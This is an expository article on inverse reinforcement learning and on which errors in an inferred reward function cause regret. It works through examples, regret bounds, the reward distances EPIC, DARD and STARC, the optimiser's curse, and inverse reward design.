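# Which errors in inferred reward functions harm decisions most

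## How an agent infers a reward and acts on it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step of behaviour, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, a learner watches another agent, the demonstrator, and infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. The learner often then acts on this estimate, so errors in it can cause the learner to act wrongly.

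Control engineers worked on much the same problem from the 1960s, calling it inverse optimal control (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They intended them for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system pursues.

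For the first use, the learner can copy what it sees if the task is to reproduce a fixed movement. Copying does not work on a highway because, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) points out, the traffic differs on every trip. The driver still makes the same trade-off each time between following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not feel able to write down the weights for this trade-off, which is why inferring them is appealing. Once the learner has a reward, it can compute a new policy when the environment changes, which a record of old actions does not allow.

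### The setting and its symbols

IRL models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and picks an action a. A transition function τ gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

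Rewards that come later count for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its worth. The expected return of a policy is the average discounted total it collects:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A policy with the highest possible J is optimal. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the usual IRL problem, the learner is given every part of the decision process except R.

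### Four steps from behaviour to an estimate

The learner first collects demonstrations D, a list of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles of driving in twelve weeks. The states were road segments and the actions were the turns at intersections.

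Next the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent's wants produce its actions. Without one, a left turn gives no evidence about what the agent wants. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) represents the behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner inverts f to find a reward that would have produced the policy it observed. If a different function g generated the behaviour, the model is misspecified. Three behavioural models dominate the literature.

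The simplest assumption about the demonstrator is that they are optimal, meaning they only take actions with the highest Q-value. Ng and Russell assumed this. If an agent applies this assumption strictly, a single mistake by the demonstrator is enough to rule out the true reward.

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

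P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action.

The maximum causal entropy model also produces noisy behaviour, but for a different reason. Under this model, the demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus at every step for the entropy of its action distribution, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the available actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) attributes the model's popularity partly to the fact that any set of demonstrations has some probability under it, even if no sensible reward would make them perfectly optimal. Methods built on the model have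 also scaled to much larger tasks than most Bayesian methods.

The two noisy models, Boltzmann and maximum entropy, are similar but can lead a learner to infer different rewards from the same behavior. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good roads from A to B. At the first junction, a driver chooses between a road that runs straight through and one that later forks in two. Under the Boltzmann model, the two options at the junction are equally good, so the straight road gets half the traffic and each arm of the fork gets a quarter. Under maximum entropy, each road gets a third. If real drivers spread evenly over the three roads, a maximum-entropy learner correctly infers that the roads are equally good. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that the forking option is better by ln 2, about 0.69, although no driver prefers it. Even so, the two models' predictions were almost equally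 accurate on 7,403 withheld taxi trips. The most likely route under maximum entropy shared 78.8% of its distance with the route driven, compared with 77.3% under the Boltzmann model.

The third step brings in a prior P(R), the probability the learner gives each reward before it observes any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. With no information about the reward, the prior might be uniform. If most states probably carry almost no reward, the prior would peak at zero, and if there are probably a few valuable goals, it would peak at both ends of the range. Methods without an explicit prior can still behave as if they had one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm, given a complete and optimal policy, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks at zero.

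Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the behavioural model:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The result is the posterior, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward given the demonstrations. The fourth step is to decide how much of the posterior to keep. Some learners keep the whole distribution, while others reduce it to a point estimate, such as its mean or the most probable reward. Many methods never compute a posterior. Bajgar and colleagues note that IRL has been used at real-world scale, in Google Maps navigation and self-driving vehicles, mostly with point estimates.

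### One choice, worked by hand

A person chooses tea over coffee, and the learner will pour the next cup. The learner considers two reward functions. Under R₁, tea is worth 2 and coffee 0, and under R₂, tea is worth 0 and coffee 1. No further rewards follow the drink, so Q equals the reward. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and starts with probability 0.5 on each reward function.

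Under R₁ the chance of taking tea is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. Under R₂ it is e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72 = 0.27. The posterior probability of R₁ is therefore

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

One cup of tea has moved R₁ from 0.50 to 0.77, and the learner pours tea.

Suppose instead that the learner had started out fairly sure that the person preferred coffee, with a prior probability of only 0.2 on R₁. Seeing the same cup of tea then raises the probability of R₁ to 0.45. R₂ is still more probable, so a learner that keeps only the most probable reward pours coffee. A learner that averages over the posterior pours tea, because tea has an expected reward of 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 and coffee has 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The two learners choose differently even though they have the same data, behavioural model and posterior.

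The average is the better guide here. The loss is 2 for wrongly pouring coffee and 1 for wrongly pouring tea, so the expected loss is 0.90 for coffee and 0.55 for tea. Ramachandran and Amir proved more generally that the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward.

### Regret as the measure of harm

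Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the estimate. If π̂ is the policy the learner adopts, then

regret = (highest J any policy can reach) − J(π̂)

where J counts the true reward, not the inferred one. Ramachandran and Amir call this policy loss. They report it separately from reward loss, which is the distance between the true reward function and the estimate.

The distance between two reward functions is a poor measure of regret. Skalse and Abate show that the Euclidean distance can be arbitrarily large when both functions rank all policies identically, and arbitrarily small when they rank them in opposite order. For example, a reward of 2 for tea and 0 for coffee is very far from a reward of 200 and 0, yet both lead the agent to choose tea. Rewards of 0.01 for tea and 0 for coffee are very close to 0 and 0.01, but lead to opposite choices. The regret in that case is only 0.01, but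 that is all there was to gain, so comparing tasks requires measuring regret as a share of the gap between the best and the worst policy. Small losses also add up over time. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.01 at every step lowers the return by 1.

Abbeel and Ng show that a learner can perform nearly as well as a demonstrator without identifying the true reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as "has just hit another car" or "is in the middle lane". A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is also within ε of the demonstrator's, for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. However, this guarantee compares the learner only with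 the demonstrator, not with the best possible policy, and it covers only the environment in which the features match.

### Where errors enter

Each stage of this process can go wrong, and the stages differ in whether more data helps.

Finite data is the most ordinary source of error. Even if every assumption is right, a coffee drinker under R₂ takes tea 27% of the time, and a learner that sees only one such cup will shift toward the wrong reward. Seeing more cups corrects this error, and also corrects a mistaken prior like the one above, provided the prior gives the true reward some probability. In that example, a second cup of tea would have raised the probability of R₁ from 0.45 to 0.73.

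More observations do not correct a wrong behavioural model. If the person takes tea every morning because the coffee machine is broken, and the learner does not know this, then ten cups will move the learner from equal odds to over 100,000 to 1 for R₁, even though they provide no evidence for it. The standard models are prone to such errors. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) observe that all three in effect assume a noisily optimal demonstrator, that human data differ detectably from what such models generate, and that no realistic amount of refinement will fully remove the mismatch.

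More data also doesn't help when several rewards fit equally well. A person for whom tea is worth −1 and coffee −3 chooses tea exactly as often as one for whom they are worth 2 and 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that different rewards can produce the same choice probabilities, in which case no number of observed choices can distinguish them. Ng and Russell already treated this as a key issue, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term "feasible set" for all the rewards that fit a given policy under a given behavioural model. If that model assumes strictly optimal behaviour, the set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal for it. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the learner's options. If it must pour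 tea or coffee, the ambiguity is harmless because both people prefer tea. If it may also pour nothing, at a reward of 0, the first person would prefer nothing and the second would still prefer tea. Gleave and Toyer similarly distinguish differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy from those that do, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited.

The last source of error is the rule an agent uses to turn the posterior into an action. The two learners described earlier chose different cups from the same posterior because they used different rules.

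In all of these, an estimate can be wrong in two ways. An error of location puts the best guess in the wrong place, as when the learner thinks that a person prefers coffee but the person prefers tea. An error of uncertainty makes the spread around the best guess too narrow or too wide. For example, Bajgar and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Chan and van der Schaar, that ties its posterior over rewards to a single estimate of Q and therefore has far less variance than the true posterior.

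The learner may also be wrong about how its uncertainties are correlated. Adding the same constant to the value of every action leaves the demonstrator's choices unchanged, so a learner can be sure that tea beats coffee by 2 and still have little idea of how much the person values either. Suppose its uncertainty about each value is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. A learner that accounts for the two values rising and falling together is still certain that tea is better, but one that treats them as independent calculates a 32% chance that coffee is better.

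The true reward may also be missing from the set of hypotheses. If the person wants the hottest drink on offer, neither R₁ nor R₂ describes that reward. Its prior probability is then zero, and updating by Bayes' theorem cannot raise it.

Misjudging the uncertainty in an inferred reward does not always make decisions worse. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, two learners with the same posterior mean can follow the same policy without loss, however confident each is, as long as both maximise expected reward and cannot learn more. Confidence matters when the learner can ask for another demonstration or decline to act, or when it gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. It also matters during inference, because the spread of the prior affects how far each observation moves the mean.

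## Which errors in a reward estimate change the decision

An error in the reward estimate harms the learner only if it changes what the learner does. A short calculation shows which parts of the error can do this.

### A bound on regret

Let π* be a policy that is best under the true reward R, and let π̂ be the policy the learner adopts because it is best under the estimate R̂. J still counts true reward, while Ĵ counts estimated reward. Adding and subtracting the estimated return of each policy splits regret into three differences:

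J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle difference is never positive, because no policy has a higher estimated return than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket is the estimate's shortfall on the truly best policy. The second is its excess on the policy the learner chose.

Now suppose that the estimated reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. The two returns of any single policy then differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which sums to ε / (1 − γ). Each bracket is at most that large, so

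regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, an error of at most 0.01 per step can therefore reduce the discounted return by up to 2. This worst case can occur with a single state and two actions whose true rewards are 0.02 and 0 per step. If the estimate is 0.01 too low for the first action and 0.01 too high for the second, both estimates are 0.01. A learner that breaks the tie by choosing the second action loses 0.02 at every step, for a discounted total of 2.

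A learner may know that its error is small on average over some sample of transitions, but it will rarely know that the error is small everywhere. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows. Let K be the largest factor by which either optimal policy, at any time step, makes some transition more often than the sample contains it. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove that regret is at most 2K / (1 − γ) times the average absolute error. With 32 states and 4 actions there are 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 possible transitions, and for a uniform sample K can reach that number. An average error of 0.001 could then come from an error of about 4 on a single transition, and a policy that makes that transition at every step would incur the full error each time.

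The direction of an error matters as much as where it occurs. An error can do harm only if it makes the best policy look worse or some other policy look better. Overrating the best policy makes the learner more likely to choose it, while underrating a poor policy makes the learner more likely to avoid it.

### Four estimates of the same three options

Suppose that options A, B and C are truly worth 10, 8 and 0, and that the learner takes whichever has the highest estimate.

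| Estimates for A, B, C | Option taken | Mean squared error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13, 5 | A | 25 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 9 | A | 27 | 0 |
| 8.9, 9, 0 | B | 0.74 | 2 |
| 10, 8, 11 | C | 40.3 | 10 |

The estimate with the lowest mean squared error leads to a regret of 2, while two estimates with errors more than thirty times as large lead to none. In the first row, every value is 5 too high. The chosen option's excess of 5 and the best option's shortfall of −5 add to zero, so the bound on regret is zero. In the second row, C is 9 too high but still looks worse than A. Adding 2 more to C's estimate, as in the last row, raises the regret from 0 to 10, the maximum here. Regret depends on whether errors change which option has the highest estimate, so it can jump even when an error grows gradually.

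The bound is close to the actual loss in both rows where the learner loses reward. In the third row, the bound is 2.1 (1.1 for underrating A plus 1 for overrating B) and the actual loss is 2. In the fourth, the bound is 11 and the loss is 10. Errors in the harmless direction can grow without limit and not change the decision. If the learner estimated C at −1,000, the mean squared error would exceed 300,000, but the learner would still take A.

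The second estimate is harmless only while A is available, because it wrongly ranks C above B. A stricter test is therefore whether the estimate ranks all policies correctly, including those the learner would not currently choose.

### Changes that keep all policies in order

Skalse and Abate show that, for a fixed environment and discount rate, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. These changes are easier to describe if the reward can also depend on the next state s′, written R(s, a, s′).

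Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant above zero. This multiplies every return by the same constant, so the order of the returns stays the same.

Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets extra reward when it enters a state with high potential and loses it again when it leaves. At γ = 0.9, suppose one state has a potential of 10 and all others have 0. Entering that state adds 9 to the agent's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it comes one step later. If the agent never leaves, it loses 1 at every step instead, and the discounted total of those losses is also 9. Along any path, all the potentials cancel except that of the starting state, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant to every reward is the special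 case in which all states have the same potential.

The third change, redistribution over successor states, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, a ticket that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails has the same expected value as one that always pays 5. Unlike the other two changes, this one depends on the transition probabilities, so the tickets would have different expected values if the coin were biased. The learner can also assign any reward to a transition that never happens, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

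Together these changes account for most of the ways an estimate can be wrong. A reward on 32 states and 4 actions consists of 4,096 numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state, so an error can point in 4,096 independent directions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that removing shaping and redistribution leaves a space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In this example, that is 32 × 3 = 96 dimensions. Errors along the other 4,000 directions change no comparison between policies. Many of these harmless directions exist only because the reward can depend on the next state. If it depended only on the current state and action, it would consist of 128 numbers and have 32 harmless directions.

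No amount of data can separate rewards that produce the same behaviour, but this ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Neither transformation changes how policies are ranked, so the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the behavioural model is right and the environment stays the same. An optimal policy reveals less, because it shows the learner what to do in that environment, but rewards with the same optimal policy can still rank the other policies differently.

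Euclidean distance doesn't account for any of this, so it can put a tiny reward very close to its own negative, as with the drinks worth 0.01. A useful distance must first remove the differences that don't change the decision. Researchers have proposed three distances that do this to different degrees.

### EPIC

Researchers usually judge an estimated reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy collects. Training takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from a problem in training rather than an error in the estimate. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to compare the estimated and true rewards without training a policy.

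EPIC first removes potential shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are both drawn at random, and let m̄ be the average of m over randomly drawn states. EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form:

canonical reward = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γ m̄

A potential Φ(s) lowers the reward of every transition out of s by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) removes it. Adding γ m(s′) removes the potential of the next state in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which ranges from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the distance.

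Nothing in this calculation uses the transition probabilities, so the result applies to any environment with the same states, actions and discount rate. The regret of acting on the estimate is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward and K has the same meaning as before. As the distance goes to zero, so does the regret. As a numerical guarantee the bound is weak. With 32 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.95, the number in front of ‖R‖₂ can reach 1.3 million times the distance.

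Skalse and colleagues also object to using ‖R‖₂, because a reward can be very large while the gap between the best and the worst policy is tiny, for instance if most of the reward is a constant. They prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret measured as a share of that gap, and that two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance and still order all policies identically in every environment.

Gleave and colleagues tested the EPIC distance in a simulated maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They estimated the reward with four learning methods, using synthetic data from the true reward, and trained new policies on each estimate. They also built a reward by hand, Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance to the true reward under two coverage distributions, one from random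 movement and one from a mixture of random and expert movement. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
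| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Among the four estimated rewards, a greater distance went with a worse policy under both kinds of coverage. Mirage was an exception. Under random coverage it was the closest to the true reward, yet it produced one of the two worst policies. As in the last row of the three-option example, the reward overrated one place and the learner headed for it. Random movement rarely reached that place, so the error hardly affected the average. The expert visited it even less, and under expert coverage alone the distance fell to 0.00005. The error showed up only under the mixture, where the agent sometimes got around the wall and then wandered off.

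Adversarial IRL trains a policy, called the generator, alongside the reward. The generators for the two rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but policies trained from scratch on the same finished rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues take this to mean that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the generators made and wrong on others. The policies trained from scratch reached transitions where the errors were large.

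### DARD

Computing EPIC's canonical form requires the reward for moving from any state to any other, including physically impossible moves. This causes no difficulty with a hand-written reward, but a learned reward has no training data for impossible moves and returns arbitrary numbers for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this problem with a home robot that teleports across a room.

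Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses a model of the environment to avoid most of these queries. In the average m(x), the next state is now one that the agent could actually reach from x. The constant m̄ gives way to k(s, s′), the average reward for moving from a state one step after s to a state one step after s′:

transformed reward = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γ m(s′) − γ k(s, s′)

The last term can still pair states that do not follow one another, but those states are close together. DARD then applies the same correlation step. Like EPIC, it removes shaping and scale but not redistribution.

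Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances, EPIC and DARD, in two simulated environments. In one of them, Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. The policy trained on the true reward had a return of 82.4, compared with 82.3 for a reward fitted by regression and only 32.8 for a reward fitted to preferences. By EPIC, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD gave the correct order, with a distance of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the regression reward.

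In the second environment, an agent moves towards a goal among bouncing balls. One test reward was a shaped version of the true reward that returned pure noise for impossible transitions. The noise could not affect any policy. This reward's distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.642 under EPIC, even though the policy trained on it earned a higher return than the one trained on the unshaped true reward (12.2 against 9.6).

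The evidence supports using DARD more for ranking estimates than for measuring loss. In Reacher, a difference of 0.014 in DARD distance accompanied a loss of more than half the return, while in the other environment a difference of 0.08 accompanied a drop from 12.0 to 10.8. Each environment had only three learned rewards. Wulfe and colleagues also report that DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because the noise in the estimate is then much larger than the differences. They adapted Reacher to avoid this by adding a reward for reaching the goal and lengthening the time between states. Gleave and colleagues' maze is one of the tasks DARD does not suit.

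Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues doubt that one exists, since it is unclear whether DARD's transformed reward orders policies in the same way as the original. They also construct a case in which DARD gives a positive distance between two rewards whose differences cannot matter. The agent moves through three states in a loop whatever it does, and both rewards are zero on every transition in the loop, so they differ only on transitions that never occur.

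### STARC

Skalse and colleagues' own proposal, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances that remove all three harmless changes. The first step removes shaping and redistribution together. One way of doing this picks any fixed policy π, such as random movement, and computes V(s), the expected return from state s under that policy. The canonical reward is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

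where S′ is the state that actually follows s and a. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and V serves as a potential that cancels any shaping. The second step divides the result by its own length, which removes scale. The third measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are.

In the version that Skalse and Abate use to judge IRL, the first step picks the shortest of all the rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. After the second step, both rewards are vectors of length 1, and the last step takes half the Euclidean distance between them. If the angle between them is θ, the result is sin(θ/2), which is 0 for rewards that order policies identically and 1 for exact opposites. A right angle gives a distance of 0.71, while a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "nearly orthogonal" is a loose description of rewards that are 0.5 apart.

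STARC distances bound regret from both sides. Suppose the estimate ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. For any such pair,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (best J − worst J) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. Some such pair also loses at least L × (best J − worst J) × distance, for another constant L above zero. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. They present this as essentially a complete answer to the question of how to measure the difference between rewards.

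The answer is complete for worst-case regret, which covers every policy change that the estimate supports. A learner that switches directly to the policy with the highest estimated reward makes only one of those changes. The four earlier estimates show the difference, with A, B and C as three actions in a single state.

| Estimates for A, B, C | Regret of the choice made | Worst-case regret | STARC distance |
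|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.64 |
| 8.9, 9, 0 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| 10, 8, 11 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |

STARC correctly gives the first estimate a distance of zero, and across the four rows its distance rises and falls with worst-case regret. But it puts the second estimate much further from the truth than the third, even though the second leads to the right choice and the third does not. The second estimate is dangerous for a learner that cannot reach A. It also makes tossing a coin between A and B look exactly as good as taking C, at 9, when switching from the coin toss to C would actually lose 9. So a small STARC distance guarantees that the learner loses little, but a large one does not show that it will lose anything.

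Skalse and colleagues tested how closely the distances follow the regret of the choice actually made, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They computed regret from the optimal policies alone. Regret had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC, 0.782 with DARD and 0.856 with the matching STARC distance. Measuring size by summing absolute values instead of squares raised the STARC figure to 0.873. How size is measured can matter more than which of the three methods is used. One variant that kept EPIC's canonical form but measured size by the largest single value had a correlation of only 0.052.

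These were random rewards in small environments, where exact calculation is possible. In a continuous version of Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct value was 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its negative, where the correct value was 2. They attribute the errors to the calculation adding up absolute values, so that noise never cancels. The estimates still put the five rewards in the expected order, but a regret bound depends on the actual distance, and these estimates are too rough to provide it.

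### The optimiser's curse

In the examples so far, the errors stayed the same whatever the learner chose. When estimates are noisy, a learner that picks the option with the highest estimated reward tends to pick one whose reward it has overestimated, which is the harmful kind of error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose that every option's estimate equals its true value plus noise that averages zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the learner picks the option with the highest one, and noise is more likely to have raised that estimate than the others. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, which on average equals the best option's true value. That value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value, so on average the learner overrates its choice.

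If ten options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 on average. The figure is 0.56 for two options and 2.51 for a hundred. Searching more options therefore produces a larger overestimate, even if each estimate is as accurate as before. Policies that share most of their steps also share most of their errors, so searching a million of them produces about the same overestimate as searching a much smaller number of policies with independent errors.

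If the noise averages zero, the estimate for the best policy is correct on average, so the bound on expected regret reduces to the curse, which is the average overestimate of the chosen policy. Expected regret can also be smaller than this bound. With ten equally good options, the learner overestimates its choice by 1.54 on average but loses nothing, because no other choice would have been better.

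The loss appears when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose there is an eleventh option that the learner knows is worth exactly 1, while the other ten are worth 0 and their estimates have noise of standard deviation 1. There is an 82% chance that at least one of the ten looks better than 1, in which case the learner chooses an option worth 0 over one worth 1. With a hundred noisy options, this is practically certain. A learner that infers rewards from behaviour can make the same mistake, because its estimates are least reliable for situations in which it seldom saw the demonstrator act. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking noisy estimates toward a prior before comparing them, which helps only if the prior is sound.

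## Errors that show only in a new environment

Some errors in a reward estimate are harmless until the environment changes. An estimate can fit every demonstration in one building and still lead the learner to the wrong choice in another, because the demonstrated behaviour never depended on the part of the reward that the estimate got wrong.

### What one environment leaves undetermined

Suppose a person in a hallway can press a button, which opens the door to a warm room, or pull a lever, which opens the door to a cold one. They get a reward of 10 for one step in the warm room and 0 for anything else. At γ = 0.9, pressing the button has a return of 9 and pulling the lever has a return of 0. A learner might instead infer a reward of 9 for pressing the button and 0 for being in the warm room. The returns are still 9 and 0, so the learner can't tell the two rewards apart from any number of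 demonstrations in this building. In another building where the wiring is reversed, the person would pull the lever, but a learner with the wrong estimate would press the button and end up in the cold room, for a true return of 0 instead of 9.

These two rewards differ by potential shaping, with a potential of 10 on the warm room. If the reward depended on the next state, the shaping term would apply to whichever door now leads to the warm room and would remain harmless. An estimate that depends only on the current state and action encodes where each door led in the first building.

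New features cause the same problem. If the demonstrator's environment has no lava, every weight on lava predicts the same behaviour. The demonstrations then don't change the learner's beliefs about that weight, provided the prior treats it as independent of the other weights. Features that always occur together are also hard to tell apart. If a robot has two sensors that agree on every square of the training map, its behaviour there depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 1 and 0 fit that behaviour as well as 0 and 1, or 5 and −4, until the robot reaches a square where the sensors disagree.

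### A path across lava

A learner must choose between two paths, with no discounting. Path A is ten steps of dirt, at −1 each. Path B is two steps of dirt and two of lava, which the learner has never seen. If the learner estimates the lava weight as 0, it values path A at −10 and path B at −2, so it takes B. If the true weight is −10, path B is worth −22 and the regret is 12.

More demonstrations on maps without lava would not have helped, but the learner could have taken into account how little it knew about lava. For example, if its belief about the lava weight had a mean of 0, it could have planned as if the weight were two standard deviations below that.

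| Standard deviation | Lava weight used in planning | Value of path B | Path taken | Regret if lava is −10 | Regret if lava is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | B | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −6 | B | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | −20 | −42 | A | 0 | 8 |

The point estimate is 0 in every row, so a learner that maximises expected reward takes path B in all three cases, because only the mean affects its choice. A cautious learner switches to path A once the standard deviation exceeds 2, but it also walks into the lava if it is too sure of its estimate. Too wide a spread can also lead to a worse choice, since the long way round wastes 8 if lava turns out to be harmless.

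### Inverse reward design

This method works only if the learner is uncertain about lava but not about dirt. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can arrive at such beliefs. The robot starts with a reward function that an engineer has written, rather than with demonstrations. This written reward is called a proxy reward, because a robot that took it literally would optimise it in place of the true one. The engineer had certain environments in mind and checked that the proxy led to good behaviour there. The robot therefore treats the proxy as evidence about what the engineer wants, and relies on it only as far as those environments justify.

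The reward is again a weighted sum of features, written w·φ, such as the number of steps on grass. The robot first plans in the training environment using the proxy and records the average feature counts φ̃ of the resulting behaviour. It then scores every candidate w for the true weights by how good that behaviour would be under w:

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the engineer could have written, each with its own feature counts. Dividing by Z(w) favors a candidate w only if the chosen proxy does better under w than the alternatives would. If the map has no lava, no proxy can make the agent step on it, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). The weight's posterior therefore equals its prior, even if the engineer explicitly gave lava a weight of 0.

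Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a finite sample of proxies. The second sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the calculation into maximum entropy IRL, as if the robot had watched β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃. The same reasoning about unseen features therefore applies to a learner that infers rewards from behaviour.

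The robot draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst-case reward over the sample. It can look for the worst weight vector once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more conservative and was much more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a finite sample may not contain a single vector that is pessimistic about every terrain.

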